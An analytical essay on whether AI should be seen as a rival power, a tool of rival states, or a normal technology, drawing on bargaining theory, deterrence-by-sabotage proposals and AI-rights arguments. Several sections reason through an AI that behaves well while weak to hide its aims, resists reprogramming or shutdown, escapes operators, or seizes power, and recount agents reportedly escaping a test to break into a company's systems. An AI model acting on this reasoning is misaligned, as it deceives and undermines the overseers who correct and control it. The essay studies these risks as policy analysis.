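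The reason to start a war between humans and AI lies mainly with the declining side. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in both Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state keeps the peace because it gains by waiting. They think this is a weakness of the models, since Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. If the models are right about AI, though, an AI that expected to grow stronger would behave well for the time being whatever it wanted, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do later.

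Goldstein adds that a rising AI might expect an attack and strike first. Fearon and Powell treat the advantage of striking first as a separate problem. With *d* at 0.2, no deal holds if a side's chance of winning is more than 0.25 higher when it attacks than when the other side does. AI seems to fit this quite well. If operators can turn off a system now but will not be able to once it has copied itself elsewhere, both the operators and the system gain a lot by moving first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes a war by itself, since European leaders had the same weapons for years before July 1914 without attacking. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems worse.

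"War" is an odd word for the early stages of such a conflict. While humans are far stronger, a preventive attack might consist of an engineer shutting down some servers, which would take little effort and almost certainly work. The model suggests that people who foresee a large shift in power should shut the servers down. They may not, because the AI is earning its owners money and because no single body makes decisions for humanity.

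Some bargains are hard to reach because they would shift power between the two sides. Israel and Syria could not easily divide the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks that bargaining over an AI's right to improve itself, or over the off-switch that many safety researchers want AI systems to have, would raise the same difficulty. Even a compromise that allowed only limited self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

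But compromise is still possible. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which a side that gives up territory becomes weaker and then faces a further demand. If each concession changes the odds only gradually, the sides never fight. The losing side gives way a little at a time, and is always indifferent between yielding and fighting. War comes when a concession makes the odds jump, and in Powell's version the jump must be large, at least *d*/(1 − *d*). So gradually giving an AI more freedom to improve itself need not end in war. It might end with humans holding almost nothing and never having had a good moment to resist, which is close to the gradual handover of decisions that some believers in AI-caused extinction fear. An off-switch is harder to concede gradually, because it either works or it doesn't.

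### No cities to spare

Once a war starts, the two sides can still limit it. Goldstein presents the choice of whether to do so as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too. Each cell lists the payoff to the side choosing the row, then the payoff to its opponent.

| | Opponent fights a total war | Opponent fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
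| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If its opponent holds back, a side gets a payoff of 0.4 by holding back too and 0.3 by escalating. If its opponent escalates, it gets 0 by holding back and 0.1 by escalating. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

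The economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies form such expectations without talking. They use focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. People asked to pick the same positive number without conferring tend to choose 1. In war, a river or a coastline can serve as a stopping place because both sides can see it and each knows that the other sees it too. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons works the same way.

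Schelling also thought that limits hold better when both sides have the same thing to lose. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for targeting the enemy's forces rather than its population, to give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. Goldstein points out that an AI might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Any copy might be able to fight, so none would clearly be a non-combatant. It might have no borders at which an advance could stop, and its data centres might stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. Distance, which makes it harder for one state to subdue another, might not matter either. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires each side to be able to do something equivalent to the other.

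Goldstein describes well what would be missing, but he probably overstates how foreign human conventions would be to an AI. He writes as if engineers will build AI agents that inherit nothing from human culture. Current systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they can explain the Geneva Conventions and would presumably choose the number 1. Knowing about a convention helps each side guess where the other might stop, even if it isn't a reason to respect the convention. An AI would also have valuable things in fixed places. If it depended on a few large data centres, these might play the role that cities play for humans, at least until it had enough copies elsewhere to do without them.

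A lack of focal points might make war less likely to begin, although Goldstein lists it among the causes of war. If both sides expect any fight to become total, they expect more destruction. Raising *d*, the share of the total value that war destroys, from 0.2 to 0.4 widens the range of deals between equals from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7. Cold War deterrence relied on a similar calculation, and it protected nobody if the calculation failed.

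### Hurricanes and ant-hills

All of this assumes that the AI wants something that people also want. Goldstein expects this mainly because it is hard to train an AI to have exactly the goals its developers intend, and because of the power-seeking argument, which Amodei thinks falls short of a proof. Goldstein's evidence that training goes wrong includes a Google DeepMind list of almost 100 documented failures and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting racist tweets. Tay shows that a system can do what its makers did not intend, but not that an AI can have an aim it would fight for or trade away.

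The goals of humans and an AI can also conflict to different degrees. The model assumes that both sides want everything at stake. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would compete with people for electricity and chips but might leave them most other things.

The AI side must also be able to act together, or there is nobody to fight or make a deal with. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might begin by going on strike against companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later set up police forces for mutual protection and impose taxes. A very large corporation run by AI systems could also grow until it rivalled a state. He does not think they need a government, because most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems could fight as guerrillas inside an existing country, perhaps beginning in a weak state. Finding out whether any AI has started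 to do these things would require evidence about how AI agents behave.

Humanity is not one actor either, which Goldstein mentions only briefly, when he suggests that leaders might use AI as a scapegoat for lost jobs. Powell's model of domestic factions shows how much this could matter. Suppose a country and an AI are equally strong and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. A united country would then accept as little as 40% of the total, and the AI would concede up to 60%. But suppose the governing party takes 90% of the country's share while in office and 10% when out of it, and has a 50% chance of staying in office in peacetime but a 90% chance after winning a war. That party would reject any deal giving the country less than about 66%. This is more than the AI would concede, so war follows, even though the country as a whole would have been better off with a deal.

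The assumption of roughly equal power is the most fragile. Goldstein limits his argument to a wide middle range of abilities, and says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". When one side is much stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting. If humanity had a 1% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, any deal that both sides preferred to war would leave humanity with between 1% and 2% of it.

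Some critics of the paper doubt that this middle range is wide. They think a dangerous AI would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival, and that working out what bargain it might accept would do little to help people survive. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an AI able to make long-term plans, unlike a hurricane, could respond to threats or offers when this served its plans. But the objection is strong as a point about power, and Goldstein's own argument strengthens it. The rapid improvement that makes power shifts so dangerous would also move AI quickly through the range in which bargaining matters. If an AI's chance of winning rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in a year, it would probably keep rising.

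### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of his causes of war. To reduce disagreement, he would develop better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, study the inner workings of AI systems, hold wargames, and design AI that reasons about evidence as people do. To limit power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, he would separate civilian from military AI and publish "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, stating which cluster of computers the AI would lose if humans lost a given city. He might even give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over a border.

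Some of these proposals work against each other. Better tests would help both sides agree on the odds, but humanity might also learn from them that its chances were about to collapse, which in the model is the reason to attack. Goldstein wants AI systems to differ from each other so that they find it harder to combine, but he also considers helping them form a democratic state, which would solve their coordination problem. His reason is that democracies have almost never fought one another, though it is hard to know whether that would hold if voters could copy themselves.

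The cap on capabilities seems to me the most important remedy for his argument, because it deals with the power shift directly and would keep AI within the range where the other remedies could work. AI companies and ambitious governments would also lose the most from it.

### Letting AI own things

Goldstein's other suggestion is to make peace more valuable through trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), published in the *Virginia Law Review*, develops this idea at length. It argues that current law puts humans and capable AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

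The trap arises because companies own their AI systems. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to reprogram it or switch it off. The system has reason to resist, since either would prevent it from achieving its goals. Its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, more reason to shut it down. Threatening it with further punishment would do little, because it already expects to be reprogrammed or shut down.

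Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, but they reject this as a route to safety because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI improved. Such a right also helps one side about as much as it hurts the other, so in many cases no set of such rights would make peace the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Corporations already have these rights, though they too are not human and do not always want what the rest of society wants. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But people could agree to give an AI some computing power in return for something like a cure for a cancer. Each exchange makes both sides a little better off, and over billions of exchanges the gains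 become too valuable to lose in a war. Once AI systems had wealth to lose, courts could also deter them with fines. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary, which seems at odds with Goldstein's earlier interest in AI citizenship.

In the two-year example, war was worth 1.44 to humanity and the best credible peace was worth 1.28. Trade would make peace worth more than war if it brought humanity more than an extra 0.08 each year, if a war would end it, and if the AI let humanity keep the gains in the second year.

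One objection comes from Fearon's own paper, which describes two gunslingers who each most want to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Repeated dealings don't deter either of them from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein could answer that trade makes each gunslinger worth more to the other alive. But this works only if the trade is worth more than everything the survivor could take.

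Some argue that trade between humans and AI would stay worthwhile for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can complete 100 designs or 100 inspections in an hour, and a person, who is worse at both, can complete one design or ten inspections. The AI gives up a whole design for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI trades half a design for each inspection, both gain, and the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of making one.

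This shows that trading with people can be better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking their land and power stations to run more AI. That depends on how much people's work is worth compared with the resources they use, and on how much the AI would lose in a war. Trade may also not be worthwhile for the AI if, as Amodei worries, dealing with humans would be more trouble than what they could offer is worth.

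An AI paid in computing power could use it to become more capable, so a trade meant to prevent war could instead shift power toward AI and cause one. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, but argue that the rights can be expected to reduce the danger wherever they would make any difference. Salib and Goldstein would also allow the law to punish AI systems for gathering power.

Critics add that the first model has only two players, a united humanity and a single AI, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Real contracts would involve competing companies and millions of copies of an AI, and a court would have to decide which copy owned the money. The companies would also have to let the AIs, their most valuable products, spend some of their time working for themselves.

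Enforcing AIs' rights and contracts may be the most serious problem. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare right against shutdown partly because people might later withdraw it, but a legislature could withdraw property rights too. They expect people to honour property rights because trade makes doing so profitable. Courts could hold an AI to its contracts only while the government was strong enough to make the AI pay.

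## The case that the rival is another state armed with AI

The state-rivalry view starts with opponents that already meet the strategists' tests. China has territory, an army, an economy that can pay for that army, and a government whose decisions bind its officials. It also publishes some of its aims. In a 2017 directive quoted in *Embodied AI*, Hudson Institute's 2025 report on robots and China, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and promised to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anyone applying Singer's formula to China can estimate its intent from documents, budgets and decades of behaviour, a record that no AI system has.

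The directive does not prove that China wants to dominate other states, because many governments want to lead in a technology. The Trump administration called its own AI plan "Winning the AI Race". But the argument holds even if Beijing has no plan for hegemony. If AI made one state far stronger than the rest, the others would have to plan around its power whatever its leaders promised, because a government can change its mind much faster than its neighbours can rearm.

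The argument also does not depend on AI having its own aims. Someone who holds this view can be alarmed even if they expect researchers to solve alignment completely, because an AI that obeys its operators is dangerous to their enemies.

### How AI could shift power between states

CNAS (2026) points out that analysts have paid more attention to whether anyone will achieve AGI than to how it would affect competition between the United States and China. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* aims to explain how either country might gain or lose power and influence. In their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues approach the question by interviewing senior figures in US national security. They look at armed force, the resources behind it and what each state can find out about the others.

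Their main military example is the missile submarine. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on these submarines being hard enough to find that some would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make as much progress by 2040 as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one began its first patrol, detection science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time it retired. An enemy that could find every submarine would have less reason to fear retaliation.

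The tenfold figure is a generous assumption. Somebody still has to build the sensors and test them at sea, where AI can't make natural conditions change any faster. Pruet and colleagues mention early work using AI to search for better superconductors, which could make magnetic detectors more sensitive, but they report no confirmed breakthrough. They also admit that researchers have rarely measured how much AI speeds up science.

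AI might also give an army an advantage in planning. A supply route might look attractive for seven moves and turn into a trap on the eighth. A commander whose software plans six moves ahead would take the route, and an opponent whose software plans ten moves ahead could set the trap. In this case, a modest gain in computing power would matter a great deal to the commander, but only if it let the software plan at least eight moves ahead.

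If AI agents can do skilled work, a country can add workers by buying chips and electricity, and its population matters less. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence. Nobody knows whether this sevenfold advantage would produce discoveries at a decisively faster rate or mostly produce more chatbots. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a government could redirect computers to national purposes in an emergency, since a country with fewer computers might organise them better.

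A lead in AI would also have to last. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, ask when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. Profits from better AI could pay for more chips, which would produce better AI, but the rival could also copy the results a few months later at a fraction of the cost. A government that misjudges how long a lead will last might overreact to a brief one or fail to respond to a permanent one.

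The remaining mechanism is intelligence gathering. AI might uncover secrets about people and about the physical world without stealing anything. It might infer what ministers said in a meeting from patterns of behaviour, or rediscover a trick in the design of a weapon. The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, but outside researchers rediscovered it years later and published it. An AI could do similar work inside a small data centre, and the state losing its secrets might not notice.

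Better information would not necessarily make anyone safer. A government that understands its opponent's weaknesses may become confident that it can win a war.

Several of the officials thought that all this depended less on the technology than on whether armies could absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't adopt AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments that AI matters, but its paper is fairly restrained. Nobody interviewed for it expressed confidence that they could predict what would happen.

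### Robots as soldiers

The Hudson Institute applies the state-rivalry argument to mobile robots. It sees only a small chance that robots will gain consciousness and destroy humanity, and thinks a hostile government is far more likely to use its lead in AI to steal technology, sabotage infrastructure, and spy on or attack Americans.

Dismissing the idea of conscious robots does not answer Amodei and MIRI, who do not think an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. The claim that the rival is another state armed with AI is much stronger. In 2025 Ukrainian agents smuggled cheap drones into Russia in commercial trucks and used them against strategic bombers. People planned the raid and chose the targets. Robots are already weapons of war, but so far states have waged the wars.

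Chinese military writers give several reasons for wanting humanoid robots. A robot shaped like a person can do many of a soldier's jobs, particularly in cities, which are built for human bodies. One humanoid would be a weak attacker, but a large group might be formidable. Robots can also draw fire away from soldiers. One Chinese analyst described casualties in street fighting as the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan, and an army of robots would reduce those casualties. In the bargaining model, robots would reduce the share of value the attacker expects to lose in a war, and so narrow the range of deals it would prefer to fighting.

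These are mostly statements of what robots might do one day. China showed off a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. When humanoids ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, fewer than 30% finished, and several of those needed human help. Hudson Institute also draws a lesson from an American company's robot dancing while a Chinese company's robots boxed, but two publicity stunts seem to be weak evidence.

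The United States has concentrated on computing power and the most advanced models, while China has put more effort into getting cheaper AI into factories and machines quickly. Other countries may use technology from both. The United Arab Emirates has agreed to host a huge data centre in partnership with Washington, and Emirati companies have shown interest in a Chinese police robot.

### Deterrence by sabotage

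Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state seemed about to pull far ahead in AI, other states would wreck its project before it could use the lead, and that this prospect should discourage anyone from starting one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Wang is an AI executive, and Schmidt, who used to run Google, also co-wrote the 2024 essay with Kissinger.

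The hypothetical project would hand AI research over to AI entirely. Its owners might make 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if that made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

If the project's owners kept control of the AI they built, they might gain a decisive strategic advantage over a rival, and if they lost control, the AI would endanger the rival along with everybody else. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project without first working out which outcome is likelier. The same logic leads to preventive war in Powell's model, though here the target would be a data centre instead of a country.

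Hendrycks and colleagues think that stopping it would be fairly easy, and they describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps.

| Step | What the rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power |
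| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

They expect the lower steps to be enough. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. A state could try to protect its computers by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in.

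Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to shield their AI projects from attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. Similarly, MAIM works only while every state's AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill city residents.

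### Seeing the project and proving who broke it

A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are designing a superintelligence or answering homework questions. Hendrycks and colleagues would begin with espionage, then use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a facility's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. The facility's owners could erase the AI afterwards, whereas a human inspector might remember secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative, and it would require each side to trust the inspecting software.

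Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, has said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, such as strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from achieving AGI.

Attribution is harder still. Training runs sometimes disappoint for no obvious reason, which gives a saboteur good cover but also weakens deterrence. A sabotaged government that blames bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. A government may also blame its rival for a failure that really was bad luck, and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack for the start of a larger war. That would help the victim interpret an attack, but it would still have to know that there was one and who did it.

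### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics object that MAIM threatens a milder consequence than nuclear deterrence did. A country that started a nuclear war expected to be destroyed, while one whose AI project fails loses only the project and can start again.

If success would be worth ten times what a superintelligence project costs, the project is a good bet unless its rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If success would be worth a hundred times the cost, they need a 99% chance. So the more valuable superintelligence looks, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this problem by letting states make other threats as well. If failure also brought retaliation costing ten times as much as the project, a 45% chance of being stopped would be enough to make the first project a bad bet. But a threat like that resembles ordinary coercion between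 great powers and carries the same risk of war.

It is also unclear when a state should act, because AI research becomes automated gradually, while a missile launch happens at a definite moment. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at research that runs with no humans involved, but from outside, a laboratory with ten human researchers left might look the same as one with none.

The incentive to attack also depends on how abruptly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues imagine one country that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. If the benefits arrive gradually, the country behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. It has a strong reason to attack only if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive. MAIM is therefore a strategy for sudden change, and a government that wrongly expected such a change might start a war over a few months' advantage.

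It is also unclear whom to threaten. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and another among a handful of companies. Beijing might persuade Washington that a company's project was too dangerous, but this would help only if Washington could make the company stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject some readers' view that the paper recommends bombing data centres. They say they are describing a situation that already exists or soon will, as Cold War analysts described mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. This is fair as far as physical attacks go, which they hope to make unnecessary. But they also advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and propose measuring progress by counting the undiscovered software flaws that could cripple a major project. A reader in Beijing would probably take this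 as advice rather than description.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at RAND, also worry about an all-out race to AGI but propose nearly the opposite remedy, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary fielded. If they are right that a country can ride out a rival's lead, that country has much less reason to sabotage the rival. Resilience also weakens MAIM directly, because the threat of sabotage will not deter a country whose AI projects can survive it.

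Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states time to reach a calmer period, in which they would build superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

### When the other side's AI is also a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* departs partly from the state-rivalry view. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI systems themselves among the threats to national security, alongside states and terrorists, and think that anyone who automates AI research at full speed with current safeguards would probably lose control of the AI. They fear that competition would make governments accept this risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere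 at three in a million. Officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a chance of losing control above 10%, and hand victory "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves".

They even borrow the comparison of AI to a country, warning that giving AI systems rights could be like creating a new nation whose population grows exponentially and soon exceeds humanity's. For this reason they would put off any decision on AI rights, whereas Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property to keep the peace.

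However, their plan relies on deterring governments. That might stop a state from building an AI that escapes, but once an AI had escaped, there would be no project left to threaten. To prevent an escape, they rely mainly on keeping chips and dangerous models away from reckless people. They accept much of the AI-as-rival view of the danger but treat other states as the only opponents worth bargaining with.

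### Whether there is one race to win

Sabotage makes sense only if somebody could win outright, and many who see China as the rival doubt that anybody could. The political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected its effects to depend on how easily militaries could copy and adopt it. In his theory, adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much it disrupts the organisation using it. Fighter pilots, for example, may resist a change that makes them less important.

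Horowitz reasoned that if companies develop the most useful AI for ordinary customers, it should spread quickly, as steel and chemicals did in the late nineteenth century, and no country will keep a lead for long. But if the best systems need enormous computing power or come out of secret military research, the countries already ahead will extend their lead. Both forecasts look partly right so far. Kahl wrote in January 2026 that the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones at drafting text and routine coding, but that the gap in computing power remained very large.

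Horowitz was writing in 2018 about systems that could each do one task. If AI can take over AI research, the comparison with electricity fails on the point that matters most to Hendrycks and colleagues, because electricity never helped to invent better electricity.

*The Myth of the AI Race* argues that the race has no single finish line. Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing over models, computing infrastructure, the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolar world, with American companies ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies ahead in spreading cheaper systems abroad and putting AI into machines.

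*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote earlier with Jim Mitre of RAND, lists five races. Four are over innovation, adoption by security agencies, adoption across the economy, and influence over the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which the United States and China both cut corners on safety and make misuse, accidental escalation or loss of control more likely. The sensible aim in that race is for nobody to win, and Kahl and Mitre propose that Washington and Beijing start by sharing information about AI incidents.

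Supporters of the single race have a good reply. Being first to the atomic bomb did not win the Cold War for the United States, but the Hudson Institute argues that it kept Western Europe free of Soviet influence, and that a Soviet monopoly would have been far worse. A sufficiently capable AI might also let one country win all of Kahl's separate races at once, by designing the factories, the robots and the chips. But the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during that time.

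So the disagreement depends on how fast and how far AI will improve, which neither side can settle by studying China. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) advise policymakers to assign probabilities to several futures and plan for more than one. They add that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of catching up. Preparing only for a race may help to start one, because American policy affects how difficult Beijing thinks catching up would be.

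## The case that AI is a technology and not a rival

Some people go beyond the worry that preparing for a race could start one, and reject the language of rivalry altogether. They think talk of an opponent, whether foreign or artificial, draws attention away from the people who build, buy and regulate AI. They make three independent arguments. The first is that institutions adopt AI slowly and stay in charge of it as they do so. The second is that the companies that own AI systems hold the power, so blaming the machine excuses its owners. The third is that people who describe AI as a threat often want something from the government.

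### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat it. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

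The prediction rests on how earlier technologies spread. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it, such as an AI code editor. A few people then adopt the product, and everyone else adapts to it later. Each step takes time because companies have to build the product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve the result.

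If this is right, Amodei's country of geniuses would be held back in its first years because hospitals, banks and ministries would be slow to give it access to their systems. It also would not appear on a particular date. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor sum up one from 2025 as the claim that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. That would be a problem for deterrence by sabotage, which requires a point at which a rival's project becomes intolerable.

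Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of reports of AI working alone. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had also added safeguards against cheating after an earlier run, and had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But the researchers accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

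Slow adoption protects people from some dangers much better than from others. A bank may take years to let an AI system approve loans, but a thief can start using one against the bank immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this. Their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations change, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new AI capability.

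The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal in this sense. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks the economic figures look normal so far but the risks do not, because AI develops abilities its makers did not expect. He therefore thinks governments may have to take extraordinary steps, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

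In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan try to define "extraordinary". They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure that does all three needs a very strong justification. They would rather invest in resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, and warn that officials who neglect it may have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

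A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

*AI as Normal Technology* is more vulnerable when it turns from the speed of AI's effects to human control. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. The claim that people *should* stay in control is also no evidence that they will. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes exercises it ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Exercises partly reflect their designers' assumptions, but these tested the institutions on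 which the argument relies.

AI companies also face fewer delays than their customers do. A company that uses its own model to write the next one does not have to find a buyer or persuade a cautious hospital to adopt it. Narayanan recognises that this could create an exception to his argument. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, he argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The talk's outline includes a section on why he is not very worried about this. The following month, he and Kapoor published an essay on two case studies, which they took as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

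Two case studies are limited evidence, but they address the right question. Narayanan and Hendrycks disagree more about whether AI will take over AI research than about what AI is today. If AI does take over that research, slow adoption in other fields will be much less reassuring.

### Who answers for the machine

Narayanan gave his talk a week before Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The break-in turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, which runs to August 2026, has none about the attack. Other people who dislike the phrase "rogue AI" responded quickly.

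In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She says the company benefits from crediting its models with autonomy and intent they don't have, because doing so lets it escape responsibility and makes the models look extremely powerful.

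The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) has a less accusing title. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complicated, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later, even if everyone is careful. On Khlaaf's account, OpenAI should have built a better test environment. But if Perrow's term fits, a better environment would make such accidents rarer without ending them, and somebody has to decide whether to run such tests at all.

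Khlaaf has a strong point about responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the agents rogue, but it also reports that the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, so OpenAI could have stopped them once it noticed.

But her claim about autonomy does not follow from this. A farmer who leaves a gate open has to pay for what his bull tramples, even though the bull chose where to go. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had told the model to behave like a hacker, but WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that, by the company's own account, no human directed it to the internet. Knowing who owns such agents is not enough to tell whether they have aims of their own, which requires evidence about their behaviour.

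In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the biggest technology companies had become geopolitical actors themselves, with a kind of sovereignty over digital space. The title adapts the term "bipolar", which describes a world where two states set most of the rules, to one where companies set many of them. As one example, he cited Facebook and Twitter's suspension of President Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

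The second Trump administration made American AI companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of releasing them, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. As a result, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. A company that accepts such a condition is obeying its government, which a rival power could refuse to do.

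Bremmer's argument works better for smaller countries and in areas where governments have not yet made rules. A government that rents all its AI from a foreign company can't order that company to do much. Even if "sovereignty" overstates the power companies have, Bremmer places that power with people whom a court can summon, so governments would not need a theory of how to deter software if the danger comes from a company.

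### What talk of threats can achieve

In the 1990s scholars of international relations, notably Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, coined the term *securitization* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, calls this a "speech act", a statement that does something by being said, as "I promise" makes a promise. Securitization works only if the audience accepts the claim. For instance, American officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European companies with good experiences of it may not agree.

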